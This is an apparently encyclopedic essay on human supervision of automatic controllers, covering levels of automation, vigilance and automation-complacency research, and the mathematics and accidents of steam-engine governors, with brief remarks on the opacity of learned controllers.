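# Human supervision of automated control systems and what changes when the controller is learned

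## What a supervisor of an automatic controller does

An automatic controller is a device or program that measures a system and acts on it to keep it near a goal. People have worked alongside such machines since the age of steam, and today they supervise them in power stations, cockpits, ships and cars. The supervisor sets the goal, monitors the controller and intervenes when it fails. Accident investigators and experimenters have found that people often monitor and intervene poorly. Engineers now face the same difficulty with learned controllers, whose rules a computer produces by training on data.

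A room thermostat and its boiler have all the parts of an automatic control system. The occupant sets a goal, say 20 °C, and a sensor measures the air temperature. The thermostat switches the boiler on when the reading falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. This is called a feedback loop, because each action changes the temperature and the new reading determines the next action. A heater on a timer has no feedback loop, because it runs for a set time regardless of the room's temperature.

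A thermostat still needs supervision after the occupant has set the temperature. If winter sunlight falls on the sensor, for example, it might read 21 °C while the room is at 16 °C. The thermostat, working as designed, then leaves the boiler off, and someone has to notice the cold, work out the cause and fix it.

### The supervisor's tasks

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic controller, watches it and intervenes when needed. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define the field. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, derives the term from the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager.

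The strict definition of supervisory control covers only cases where the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and actuators, so that it can respond to new information without human input. A broader definition also includes computers that only process data for a display, or that expand a short command into many small steps without immediate feedback. The two kinds of system can look the same to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer and so may not know whether it is correcting its own errors or following a fixed sequence of steps.

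A simple example of supervision is a lift operator who sees a passenger hurrying over and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing. Larger jobs, such as using a remote arm from a ship to remove nuts from bolts on the seabed, follow a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct, monitor, intervene and learn.

1. Planning means deciding what the computer should do automatically and when it should stop.
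2. Instructing means programming that plan. The arm is to grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull. If the pull meets strong resistance the nut is still on the thread, so the arm lets go, turns back and tries again.
3. Monitoring means watching the normal run to see that it is satisfactory, and making small adjustments while the automatic control continues.
4. Intervening means breaking into the loop, to stop one task and start another, to deal with an emergency, or to make a repair. Here the operator might seize the manual control because the arm has slipped off the bolt.
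5. Learning means drawing from the experience whatever will make the next plan better.

The supervisor moves quickly between monitoring and adjusting, returns to give new instructions over a somewhat longer interval after intervening, and applies what they learn to planning only over a long one. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, lists six functions instead of five because it treats diagnosing problems as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This distinction is useful in the cold room, where noticing the chill is monitoring and finding the sunlit sensor is diagnosis. A person who only notices the chill may turn the dial up to 25 °C and overheat the house after sunset.

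The supervisor's share of this work varies from plant to plant. In the nuclear stations that Sheridan and Hennessy described, electronics triggered the emergency insertion of control rods and the injection of coolant in extreme conditions. Operators took over afterward, and they handled less threatening failures entirely themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief at the time that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine situations, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for them.

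### Levels of automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and arms, gives a ten-level scale for how much of a job the machine does. At level one the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it tells the person its choice and goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. Above that it acts and reports afterwards, then reports only on request, and at level ten the person has no say. If the supervisor is not paying attention, the machine waits at level five but goes ahead at level six.

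A paper by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman on the STS Roundtable site quotes Sheridan's remark from 2000 that the scale's levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman objects that a single line from manual to automatic covers only cases in which more automation means less human control. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a refinement that separates four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out), so that a designer can automate one heavily and leave another to the person.

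For cars, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, sorts driving features into six levels according to what the driver and the system each do while the feature is on.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment in an emergency | Drives |
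| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2, partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout, supervises, takes over at once when needed |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and asks for help when it cannot continue | Need not watch, but must respond in time to a request to intervene |
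| 4, high driving automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and can bring the car to a safe stop unaided | Rides as a passenger |
| 5, full driving automation | Does the same wherever and whenever a typically skilled driver could drive | Rides as a passenger |

The awkward boundary is between Levels 2 and 3 of driving automation. Up to Level 2, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, describes the person's role as "You drive, you monitor", even though at Level 2 their hands and feet may have little to do. The driver has to watch the road because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events on it. At Level 3 the person may look elsewhere but must still intervene when asked, so safety depends on the system detecting its own limits early enough to call for help. SAE International still expects the person to notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension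 part, without being asked.

These levels describe roles and do not measure ability. The manufacturer determines a feature's level from its design, and a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver under the standard. "Level 2" therefore specifies what the person behind the wheel is supposed to do, but it is not evidence that anyone is doing it.

### Rules that people write and rules that come from training

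A policy is the rule by which a controller turns what it observes into what it does. The thermostat's policy fits into one sentence. A slightly better heater might set its output in proportion to the shortfall:

heat = *K* × (goal − measured temperature)

where *K* is a number that an engineer picks, and the heat stays between zero and the boiler's maximum. Anyone who can read this line can work out what the heater will do at 3 °C, even if the house has never been that cold.

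A learned policy is the product of training, either on recorded data or by trial and error, and usually takes the form of a neural network's weights. These are the numbers the network uses to multiply and add its inputs, layer after layer, to produce an output. Even a very small network, with two input measurements, two layers of 64 units and one output, has 4,417 of them. Anyone can inspect these numbers, but nobody can tell from them how the heater will behave at 3 °C. Feeding that temperature into the network shows what happens in that one case, but only if someone thinks to try it.

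Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually in a simulation at first, and after each one receives a score called a reward. For a heater, the reward might fall with every unit of fuel burned and every degree the temperature is away from 20 °C. A training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that led to higher total reward become more likely. After many thousands or millions of trials, the policy may be very good at earning the reward in situations that came up during training, but nothing guarantees how it will act in others.

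This avoids part of the obstacle that the 1984 report described. Nobody has to write out the equations for an unusual situation, though somebody still has to put the criteria into the reward. The drawback is opacity. A controller is opaque when a person cannot work out its behaviour in a new situation by reading its rules. Training can produce a short list of readable rules, and a hand-written program of many thousands of lines may be opaque to the pilot who depends on it, even if its programmers could trace every branch. But large learned networks are nearly always opaque, to their designers as well as to the pilot. That matters for supervision because, as Sheridan and Hennessy put it, the ability to predict the consequences of actions is fundamental to the notion of control, and the operator needs some of that ability.

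### How watching breaks down

Two of the familiar failures occur during monitoring. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals the longer they keep watch. A guard watching a wall of screens might spot an intruder in the first ten minutes but miss another in the second hour. *Automation complacency* is checking an automatic system less often than its real failure rate warrants, and so missing failures. For example, a householder who stops checking the boiler's pressure gauge after several years without trouble might miss a slow leak. The definition refers to the failure rate because rarely checking a machine that almost never fails may be a sensible use of attention.

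A person shows *automation bias* when they follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave none. For example, a driver might follow the satnav onto a road that a sign marks as closed.

Other failures begin when the supervisor misunderstands or does not know what the machine is doing. A controller's mode determines how it responds to a given input or situation, and *mode confusion* means acting on a false belief about which mode the controller is in or what it will do next. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks the cruise control is on lifts a foot from the pedal, and the car slows down in fast traffic. In an *alarm flood*, alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. If a broken pump sets off two hundred warnings within a minute, the operator may be unable to find the one that identifies the broken pump.

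The last two appear when the person has to act. *Skill decay* is the loss of manual or diagnostic ability through lack of practice. For example, a driver who has relied on automatic parking for five years scrapes a wall when the sensors fail. In a takeover, control passes from the machine to the person. A *failed takeover* is one in which the person does not gain control in time or uses it wrongly. For example, the steering assistance cuts out halfway round a bend while the driver is looking at a phone, and the car is in the other lane by the time the driver looks up.

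### Whether the failures come from the person or the machine

On one view, these failures must persist when the controller changes, because they come from human attention. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) holds that continuously monitoring a reliable system dulls attention and makes people less sensitive to abnormal events, until oversight can become a formality. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) traces both complacency and automation bias to people trusting the technology too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) takes the argument furthest, claiming that "Oversight degrades the overseer." The paper argues that people matter most in rare events and situations that call for deep familiarity, which are also where automation leaves them least prepared, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. Because someone who has seen ten thousand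 correct outputs in a row will stop looking closely, this reasoning applies whether a person wrote the controller's rule or a machine learned it.

On the other view, what the controller shows and how it fails matter more. Sheridan and Hennessy already leaned this way when they discussed trust. They thought that a supervisor's reliance on a system depends greatly on what he or she can find out about its state, particularly in an emergency, and that trust should become more accurate with time if the system gives reasonable feedback. Engineers who write a controller by hand know many of the limits they built into it and can attach an alarm to each, but a learned policy may go wrong at a point that nobody marked. The failure can then be silent, meaning that no alarm sounds and the output looks normal, so even an alert supervisor has little evidence of it. Some of the old failures could therefore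 get worse, while others might fade or change form. It is not obvious, for example, what mode confusion would mean for a controller that has no named modes.

Better displays do not settle the matter in favour of this second view, because the same 1984 report cites a 1982 finding that fairly inexperienced operators may hand a task to a computer even when readily available evidence shows that they do it better and faster themselves. The two accounts are also compatible. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), which deals with AI models that leave out safety-critical findings when given a narrow task, combines them in predicting that, in medicine, the model will omit a finding and the clinician, because of automation bias, will not independently recover it.

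An experiment could test this disagreement by holding the failure rate steady and changing only how failures appear. If supervisors miss about as many failures as before, the problem is mostly attention, and it applies fully to learned controllers. If they miss far more or far fewer, researchers need to know how learned controllers actually fail, and the answer may well differ between a vigilance decrement and a botched takeover.

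## The steam-engine governor and the first theory of unstable control

A steam engine speeds up when its load falls and slows down when its load rises. On the first American farm engines, a man corrected this by hand at the throttle, which Farm Collector, a magazine about old farm machinery, calls difficult and not too satisfactory. The flyball governor automated this work. James Watt adapted it for steam engines in 1788 from a device that millers already used on windmills. By 1868, England alone had about 75,000 governors, according to *The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (2021), a survey of the mathematics that grew out of them.

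### How the governor works

A belt or a set of gears from the engine's flywheel turns an upright spindle. Two heavy balls hang from the spindle on hinged arms, and links join the arms to a sleeve that slides up and down the spindle. A lever connects the sleeve to a valve in the steam pipe. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward, the sleeve rises and the lever narrows the valve, so the engine gets less steam and slows. When a mill hand connects another loom and the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. Ball and Holmes write in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos* that the design "uses the disturbance itself" to produce the correcting force.

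The governor holds speed only approximately, because the balls need a change of speed before they move at all. If the arms are light, the balls hang at a distance *h* below the point where the arms meet, and *h* depends only on how fast the spindle turns:

*h* = *g* / Ω²

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity and Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. At 50 revolutions a minute *h* is about 36 cm, and at 52.5 it is about 32 cm. Each height of the balls corresponds to one opening of the valve, so a loaded engine can draw the extra steam it needs only by running a little slower. Welbury (1903), in *The Speed Regulation of Steam Engines, Stationary and Marine*, gives the example of an engine that makes 100 revolutions a minute at full load and 105 with no load. He was a practising engineer from Leeds, and he told his audience that no governor, however sensitive, could avoid some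 change of this kind.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), thought the difference important enough to need two words. A machine that cuts its driving power, or adds resistance, in proportion to its excess speed settles at

speed = *V* + (*P* − *R*) / *F*

where *V* is the intended speed, *P* the driving power, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the correction. Whenever *P* and *R* differ, some error remains for good. Maxwell called such a device a moderator, and Watt's governor is one. He kept the word "governor" for machines that go on increasing the correction for as long as any error lasts, and so bring the speed back exactly.

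### Hunting

Most mills could tolerate a lasting error of a few per cent. Nineteenth-century engineers had more trouble with hunting, in which the governor moves up and down without settling and the engine runs alternately too fast and too slow. The popular book *All About Engines* explains that the name comes from the way a disturbed governor always seems to be hunting for variations in the engine that are not really there. *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations* (2025) recounts that engineers were baffled when the same design ran steadily on one engine and oscillated on the next.

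Charles Porter's *Engineering Reminiscences* (1908) describes one case in detail. In the 1850s Porter, a New York lawyer turned engineer, built a machine that dressed building stone with six steam-driven hammers, each striking 300 blows a minute. The load on the engine was constant, yet the governor kept moving a short distance up and down, and the speed swung by about 12 per cent over a six-second cycle. Faster blows cut deeper, so the machine left ridges about a fiftieth of an inch high, and Porter had to employ three or four stone-cutters to chisel them off. He was writing from memory some fifty years later, but his figures agree with one another. The stone moved under the hammers at 40 inches a minute, so a six-second cycle should leave a ridge every 4 inches, which is the spacing he reports.

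Hunting comes from delay. When the engine runs too fast, the sleeve rises and reduces the steam supply, but the heavy flywheel takes time to slow down. The sleeve is still high when the speed returns to normal, so the engine slows below its proper speed. The sleeve then comes down late and lets in too much steam, and the engine overshoots again. Whether each overshoot is smaller or larger than the one before depends on a few quantities.

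### The condition for settling

Two equations capture the essentials:

*m x″* + *b x′* + *k x* = *a w*

*J w′* = −*c x*

*x* is the height of the sleeve above its position when the engine runs steadily under its present load, and *w* is the engine's speed above its steady value. A prime means a rate of change, so *x′* is the sleeve's velocity and *x″* its acceleration. The first equation is Newton's law for the governor. The moving parts have mass *m*, a friction *b* resists them in proportion to their velocity, a pull *k* draws the sleeve back toward its steady position, and each unit of extra speed lifts it with force *a*. In the second equation, each unit of sleeve height reduces the driving effort by *c*, and a larger flywheel inertia *J* makes the speed respond more slowly.

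Differentiating the first equation and replacing *w′* with −*c x*/*J* leaves one equation for the sleeve alone:

*m x‴* + *b x″* + *k x′* + (*a c*/*J*) *x* = 0

Solutions have the form *x* = *e*^(*st*), where *s* must satisfy the cubic

*f*(*s*) = *m s*³ + *b s*² + *k s* + *a c*/*J* = 0

A cubic has three roots, each corresponding to a motion of the engine. The motion dies away if the root's real part is negative and grows if it is positive, so the engine settles only if all three real parts are negative. Roots with an imaginary part describe a swing.

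The three roots add up to −*b*/*m*, so we try that value in the cubic. The first two terms cancel and leave *f*(−*b*/*m*) = *a c*/*J* − *b k*/*m*.

- If *J b k* is greater than *m a c*, this number is negative. Since *f*(0) is positive, one real root lies between −*b*/*m* and 0. The other two must then have a negative sum and a positive product, which is possible only if both have negative real parts. Every disturbance dies away.
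- If *J b k* is less than *m a c*, the number is positive. Since *f* is negative for very large negative *s*, a real root lies below −*b*/*m*, and the other two must add up to something positive. They cannot be real, because *f* is positive for every *s* from zero upward. They are a pair that describes a swing of growing size.

So the condition for settling is *J b k* > *m a c*. With *J* = *m* = 1, *b* = 2 and *k* = 3, the system settles if *a c*, the overall strength of the governor's response, is less than 6.

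| *a c* | Size of each swing compared with the one before | Lasting speed error for one unit of extra load |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About half | 0.75 |
| 6 | The same | 0.5 |
| 8 | About one and a half times | 0.375, if the engine could settle |

The last column follows from adding a constant load *d* to the second equation, which shifts the steady speed by *k d*/(*a c*). A stronger response makes the governor more accurate but also brings it closer to hunting. Doubling *a c* from 4 to 8 would halve the lasting error, but the engine's speed would never settle. Maxwell had seen this happen, and wrote that if a machine's governing power keeps being increased, it usually reaches a limit at which the disturbance turns into a jerking oscillation. Welbury also warned shipping engineers 35 years later that the finer the governor, the less stable it is.

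Weakening the pull *k* lowers both the error and the margin of stability, so the trade-off remains. In this model, no stable engine can have a lasting error smaller than *m*/(*J b*) per unit of load. To lower this limit, an engineer needs lighter moving parts, a heavier flywheel or more friction.

Stability requires friction. If *b* = 0, the condition becomes 0 > *m a c*, which is never true, so even a weak governor makes the engine's swings grow. With *a c* = 1 and the other numbers as before, each swing is nearly 80 per cent larger than the last.

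### Maxwell's analysis and Vyshnegradskii's

Maxwell used the same method but did not study the same machine. His main worked example is a governor by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, which kept a spinning coil at constant speed in experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, as the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor* records. In Jenkin's device, spinning weights rub against a loose wheel. The rubbing slows the shaft directly, and it also turns the wheel, which tightens a brake. Maxwell's condition for stability was

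(*F*/*M* + *Y*/*B*) × *Y*/*B* > *G*/*B*

where *M* and *B* are the inertias of the machine and the wheel, *Y* is the fluid-like resistance to the wheel's motion, *F* is the direct rubbing force for each unit of excess speed and *G* is the braking added as the wheel turns.

Unlike Jenkin's governor, the simplified model has a pull *k* that returns the sleeve to a resting place, and it leaves out the direct rubbing *F*. As a result, Jenkin's governor can remove the speed error completely and still be stable, while the simplified engine with *k* = 0 never settles. If the friction *Y* is zero, Maxwell's stability condition fails, as it does in the simplified model, and the governor goes into what he called a "dancing motion" that grows until the parts reach the end of their travel. His remedy was to hang the wheel's weight in a viscous liquid. He also tried to analyse a compound governor with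 three moving parts, but this led to a fifth-degree equation, and he admitted that he could not find the complete conditions for stability.

The simplified model is closer to the work of Ivan Vyshnegradskii, a professor in St Petersburg who published his analysis in 1876. He treated the engine as something that accumulates the governor's corrections and the governor as a mass with friction and a restoring force, according to The Science Bookstore's *an early and significant paper in the history of information theory* (2012), a dealer's description of the original paper, which adds that he did not know of Maxwell's. In the form that Ball and Holmes give, his condition for a Watt governor is

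*b J* ω₀ / (2 *m L*) > 1

where ω₀ is the engine's running speed, *L* is the load, and *b*, *J* and *m* mean friction, flywheel inertia and ball mass as before. Heavy balls and a light flywheel invite hunting, and below a critical amount of friction the engine cannot run steadily at all.

This seems to contradict Porter, who fixed his engine by trying to reduce friction in the governor. Three experts had told him to buy a larger engine and a much heavier flywheel. He thought this advice unreasonable, though the formula supports the part about the flywheel. He believed that friction in the governor's joints held it in place until the speed had changed enough to overcome the friction, and that the governor then moved too far. He built a new one with a long joint at the top, a heavy central weight and one-pound balls that turned at 300 revolutions a minute, compared with 50 for the old governor.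 The oscillation stopped, and the sleeve appeared motionless.

Part of the answer is that there are two kinds of friction. The *b* in the equations stands for resistance that grows with velocity, like honey's resistance to a spoon, and absorbs the energy of a swing. The friction in a dry joint resists a push even when nothing is moving. The second cause of hunting that Welbury listed was a governor too weak to overcome the friction in its own linkage. When engineers wanted friction, they added a dashpot, a small piston in a cylinder, so that they could control the amount.

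Vyshnegradskii had left dry friction out to make his equations solvable, and other mathematicians criticized him for it. The Soviet mathematicians Andronov and Maier later included it and proved that an engine that meets his condition still settles after a disturbance of any size. That makes Porter's explanation less certain, unless the friction in his governor's joints was greater at rest than in motion. Porter had changed the balls, the speed and the joint at the same time and never tested the changes separately, and in his eighties he changed his mind about which had mattered.

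Engineers could therefore use the theory to decide which way to adjust a governor, but it was less useful for predicting whether a given engine would hunt. In 1903, Welbury still thought the governor "more a subject for experiment than for mathematics", because friction in a single joint could invalidate even the most careful calculation.

### What attendants did

Few records describe the people who minded these engines. Engineers wrote about governors and newspapers reported explosions, but neither wrote much about ordinary shifts.

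Some of the work was supervisory in the sense Sheridan later gave the word. Welbury describes how to bring a second steam-driven generator into service beside one running at full load. The idle engine turns at 105 revolutions a minute and the loaded one at 100, and connecting them out of step could wreck the electrical equipment. So someone adjusts a spring on the idle engine's governor until the speeds match, connects the generator, and then gradually raises the setting until the second engine carries its share of the load.

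The governor also showed how the engine was running. Porter's new one stood at one height when the engine ran idle, lower when the hammers were working, and lower still when the engine was dragging the loaded stone tables. He could not see any difference in the engine's speed, but he could see the governor move. A hunting governor was just as easy to notice. It is harder to establish what attendants listened for, since the accounts mostly describe things people saw, such as a wheel turning too fast or sparks coming off a belt.

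### When the governor or its belt failed

A belt-driven governor fails dangerously if the belt breaks or slips off its pulley. The balls stop turning and sink, as they would on a slow engine, and the valve opens wide. The mechanism is working as designed but on a false measurement, like the thermostat with the sun on its sensor. Unless something else shuts off the steam, the engine accelerates. The force pulling the flywheel's rim apart grows with the square of the speed, so at twice the normal speed it is four times as great.

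This happened at the American Wire Company's mill in Cleveland in 1896, as American Machinist (1996) retold from its own report of the time. Around midnight, an engine driving a rod mill began to run fast, which strained the governor belt. An engineer saw the danger and tried to close the throttle, but the belt broke first. The engine ran away and its flywheel, 24 feet across and weighing 50,000 pounds, burst. One 300-pound piece landed 680 feet away in Lake Erie. The engineer was knocked into the basement, half-conscious, and crawled to a boiler to try to shut its valves.

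One morning in October 1891, power from the main engine at the Amoskeag textile mills in New Hampshire was erratic for hours. The New England Historical Society's *The Amoskeag Mill Disaster of 1891* describes how carding machines on one side of the engine were stopping while looms on the other side ran too fast. When a superintendent asked the engineer, Samuel Bunker, what was wrong, he replied, "There is nothing that I know of, but I'll see," and went down to the engine. Moments later an assistant looked through a window, saw the flywheel turning far too fast and started to cut the power. The 64-ton wheel flew apart before he had finished, killing Bunker and two other workers. A panel of engineers thought the most likely cause was a failing connection between the drive belts and the mill's shafting, but nobody ever proved it.

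Not every burst flywheel can be counted as a governor failure. The newspaper report *Bursting of a Flywheel* attributes a fatal accident at a Pittsburgh ironworks to the engine "becoming ungovernable", which could describe a broken governor, a stuck valve or a sudden loss of load. Power Magazine (1905) ruled out overspeed in another wreck because the fragments had not travelled far enough, and concluded that a bearing support had failed first.

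Inventors responded to runaways with devices that did not depend on an attendant's reflexes. One US patent from the 1890s, *Steam-engine*, includes an auxiliary mechanism to keep the speed regular after the governor belt breaks or comes off. Philip Eckenroth of Philadelphia designed a device that stops the engine instead, described in *Stop mechanism for engines* (1899). A lug on the governor's rod moves freely between two levers. If it rises or falls too far, it strikes one of them and releases a trigger, and a falling weight then shuts off the steam. Because the device trips at the low end as well as the high end, it should catch a broken belt, but it would do nothing if the governor jammed halfway. An engine still turning without steam could also suck water out of its condenser and smash the cylinder, so Eckenroth's design let air into the exhaust pipe. Automatic stops became an established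 trade. Grace's Guide's *James Tate and Co* records a Bradford firm's electric stop motion in 1887 and an advertisement for it in 1924.

### A visible rule and a hidden fault

The governor is a useful baseline for judging later controllers because anyone in the engine room could trace the linkage that determined its behavior. This made hunting easy to notice, but it was still hard to understand because it arose from the combination of governor, flywheel and load, and nobody could find the cause by inspecting the governor alone. Maxwell's paper came eighty years after Watt's governor, and Maxwell remarked that inventors naturally attend to the way a machine is meant to act and overlook its other possible motions. When Porter showed his governor in London in 1862, many engineers explained to him how it worked, but by his account none of them mentioned friction.

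Maxwell and Vyshnegradskii showed how to calculate that fault from a few measurable quantities. Maxwell explained how to obtain two of his by running the machine at two different driving powers and comparing first the speeds and then the positions of the brake, but no comparably short test exists for a large neural network.

The engineer at Cleveland saw what was happening and reached for the right control, but he ran out of time. A takeover can therefore fail even when the controller is very simple and the operator can see what is going wrong. Taking over by hand also doesn't remove the delay that causes hunting, because a person at a throttle reacts late too and can overcorrect, as operators of process plants later did.

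## Laboratory studies of people watching reliable machines

During the Second World War, Royal Air Force radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the blip of a German submarine. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind, describes how the observers missed more blips the longer they watched, though they were well trained and had every reason to try. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

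### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's Clock Test reproduced the waiting involved in radar work without the aircraft or the radar. A person watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one every second, and had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between.

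Detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. The half-hour break restored it fully. Mackworth also had one group wait for a telephone message while they watched. They did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to expect more signals then. That made no difference to their detection.

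Later experimenters found the same decline in many tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. In the 1960s, however, Adams and his associates used complex displays with between 6 and 36 places where a signal might appear, and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. A control room looks more like Adams's displays than like Mackworth's clock, so its operators may miss signals from the start instead of getting worse over the first half hour.

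Psychologists still disagree about why detection falls. They argue mostly in terms of signal detection theory, in which every movement of the pointer gives the watcher a varying amount of evidence for a skip. Skips give more evidence on average than ordinary steps, but an ordinary step sometimes gives more than a skip. The watcher reports a skip whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations.

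Suppose that *d′* is 3 and that the threshold lies 2 standard deviations above the average for an ordinary step. The watcher then catches 84 per cent of the skips and wrongly reports 2.3 per cent of the ordinary steps. An hour later the same person catches only 69 per cent. At least three different changes could have produced that fall:

| What changed | Skips caught | Ordinary steps wrongly reported |
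|---|---|---|
| The threshold rose from 2 to 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity fell from 3 to 2.5 | 69% | 2.3% |
| The watcher looked away 18% of the time | 69% | 1.9% |

The three cases differ only in their false reports, and in many experiments people make so few of these that the cases are hard to tell apart. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this research, describes two 1963 studies that reached opposite answers. Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold had risen, and J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity had fallen. An early proposal was that thresholds shift when events come slowly and sensitivity falls when they come fast. The review gives reasons to doubt the claim about sensitivity. One is that people on a long watch may stop attending to the display for a while, and in the standard calculation that looks like a stricter threshold combined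 with lower sensitivity. The third row of the table shows this, with an apparent *d′* of about 2.6 and a stricter threshold, although neither sensitivity nor threshold has changed while the person is looking.

Someone who has become reluctant to report doubtful signals might report more of them under a rule that false alarms carry no penalty, but the rule will not help someone who is looking away.

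### A monitor that misses some faults

Mackworth's watchers had to find every signal themselves, whereas the supervisor of an automatic system has to catch the few that the machine misses. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how well people do that.

Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. In the main experiment they had three tasks at once. They kept a marker on a target with a joystick and managed the fuel supply, both by hand. They also watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. An automatic monitor detected and dealt with most of these, and the person had to catch the ones it missed.

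The experimenters varied only the pattern of those misses. The monitor caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions throughout for some people and 9 of every 16 throughout for others, and for the rest it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Each person worked four 30-minute sessions. People whose monitor had a constant reliability caught 33 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose monitor alternated caught 82 per cent. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

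In a second experiment, people only had to watch the engine gauges. They detected nearly all the failures, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people missed them when they had three tasks because they lost the habit of looking at the gauges.

People did badly with both constant monitors, including the one that missed 7 malfunctions out of 16, even though two hours of working with it gave them ample evidence that it was poor. The popular explanation, that people stop watching a machine because it is so good, therefore doesn't fully account for the result. When the monitor's reliability was constant, people seem to have settled on a way of dividing their attention and kept to it, while those with the alternating monitor had a reason to revise theirs every ten minutes.

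Even the more reliable automated monitor failed about 12 times an hour, far more often than any system an airline would install. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore made the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Among people who had other tasks as well, and among those who only watched a simple display, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the complex monitoring task caught it equally often in both periods.

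This suggests that people can miss a failure because other work competes for their attention, as in the 1993 study, or because the task is monotonous, as with the clock. Monotony can affect even someone with no other work. Relieving a busy operator of every other duty may therefore make monotony worse, and it helps only if the remaining display is interesting enough to hold attention.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, temporarily handed the automated task back to the person. In one version a model determined the timing, and in another the timing depended on how well the person had been performing. Both versions improved monitoring afterwards. The drawback is that the person must temporarily do by hand a job that the machine usually does better.

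Noticing a failure is only useful if the person then acts. In *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999) put 20 drivers in a simulator of a road where cars drive themselves in close convoys. The gap to the car in front was one second in one condition and a quarter of a second in another, which is about seven metres at 100 km/h. Heart rate and the drivers' own ratings indicated that automated driving took less effort than ordinary driving. The system then failed, and the car began to close up on the one ahead. Drivers had to take over the speed control to keep a comfortable distance, but only half of them did.

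With only 20 drivers, "half" is a loose estimate, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. It is also unclear whether the other ten failed to notice the emergency, because the drivers as a group rated it the riskiest part of the experiment. Some may have seen the gap shrinking and waited for the system to correct it. De Waard and colleagues concluded that if a system can fail and leave the driver to recover control, the driver should not have a passive role and the failure should be conspicuous.

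### Following a machine that is wrong

In the studies described so far, the machines failed by doing nothing. A machine can also give a wrong instruction. Linda Skitka's *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a late-1990s report to NASA, tested both kinds of failure in one experiment.

Eighty students at the University of Illinois at Chicago each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a red or blue button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into its red zone. The markers and gauges produced 100 events that required a response. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced each event and told them what to do. The aid stayed silent at 6 of the 100 events, and at another 6 it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka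 told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 at which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | None to follow |
| Correct responses, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Missing an event because the aid is silent is an error of omission, and obeying a wrong instruction from the aid is an error of commission. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students who had never had an aid. They also obeyed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six.

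The students with the aid still did better overall. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost 2.3 through omissions and 3.9 through commissions, for a net gain of 5. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, their advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong about one time in five.

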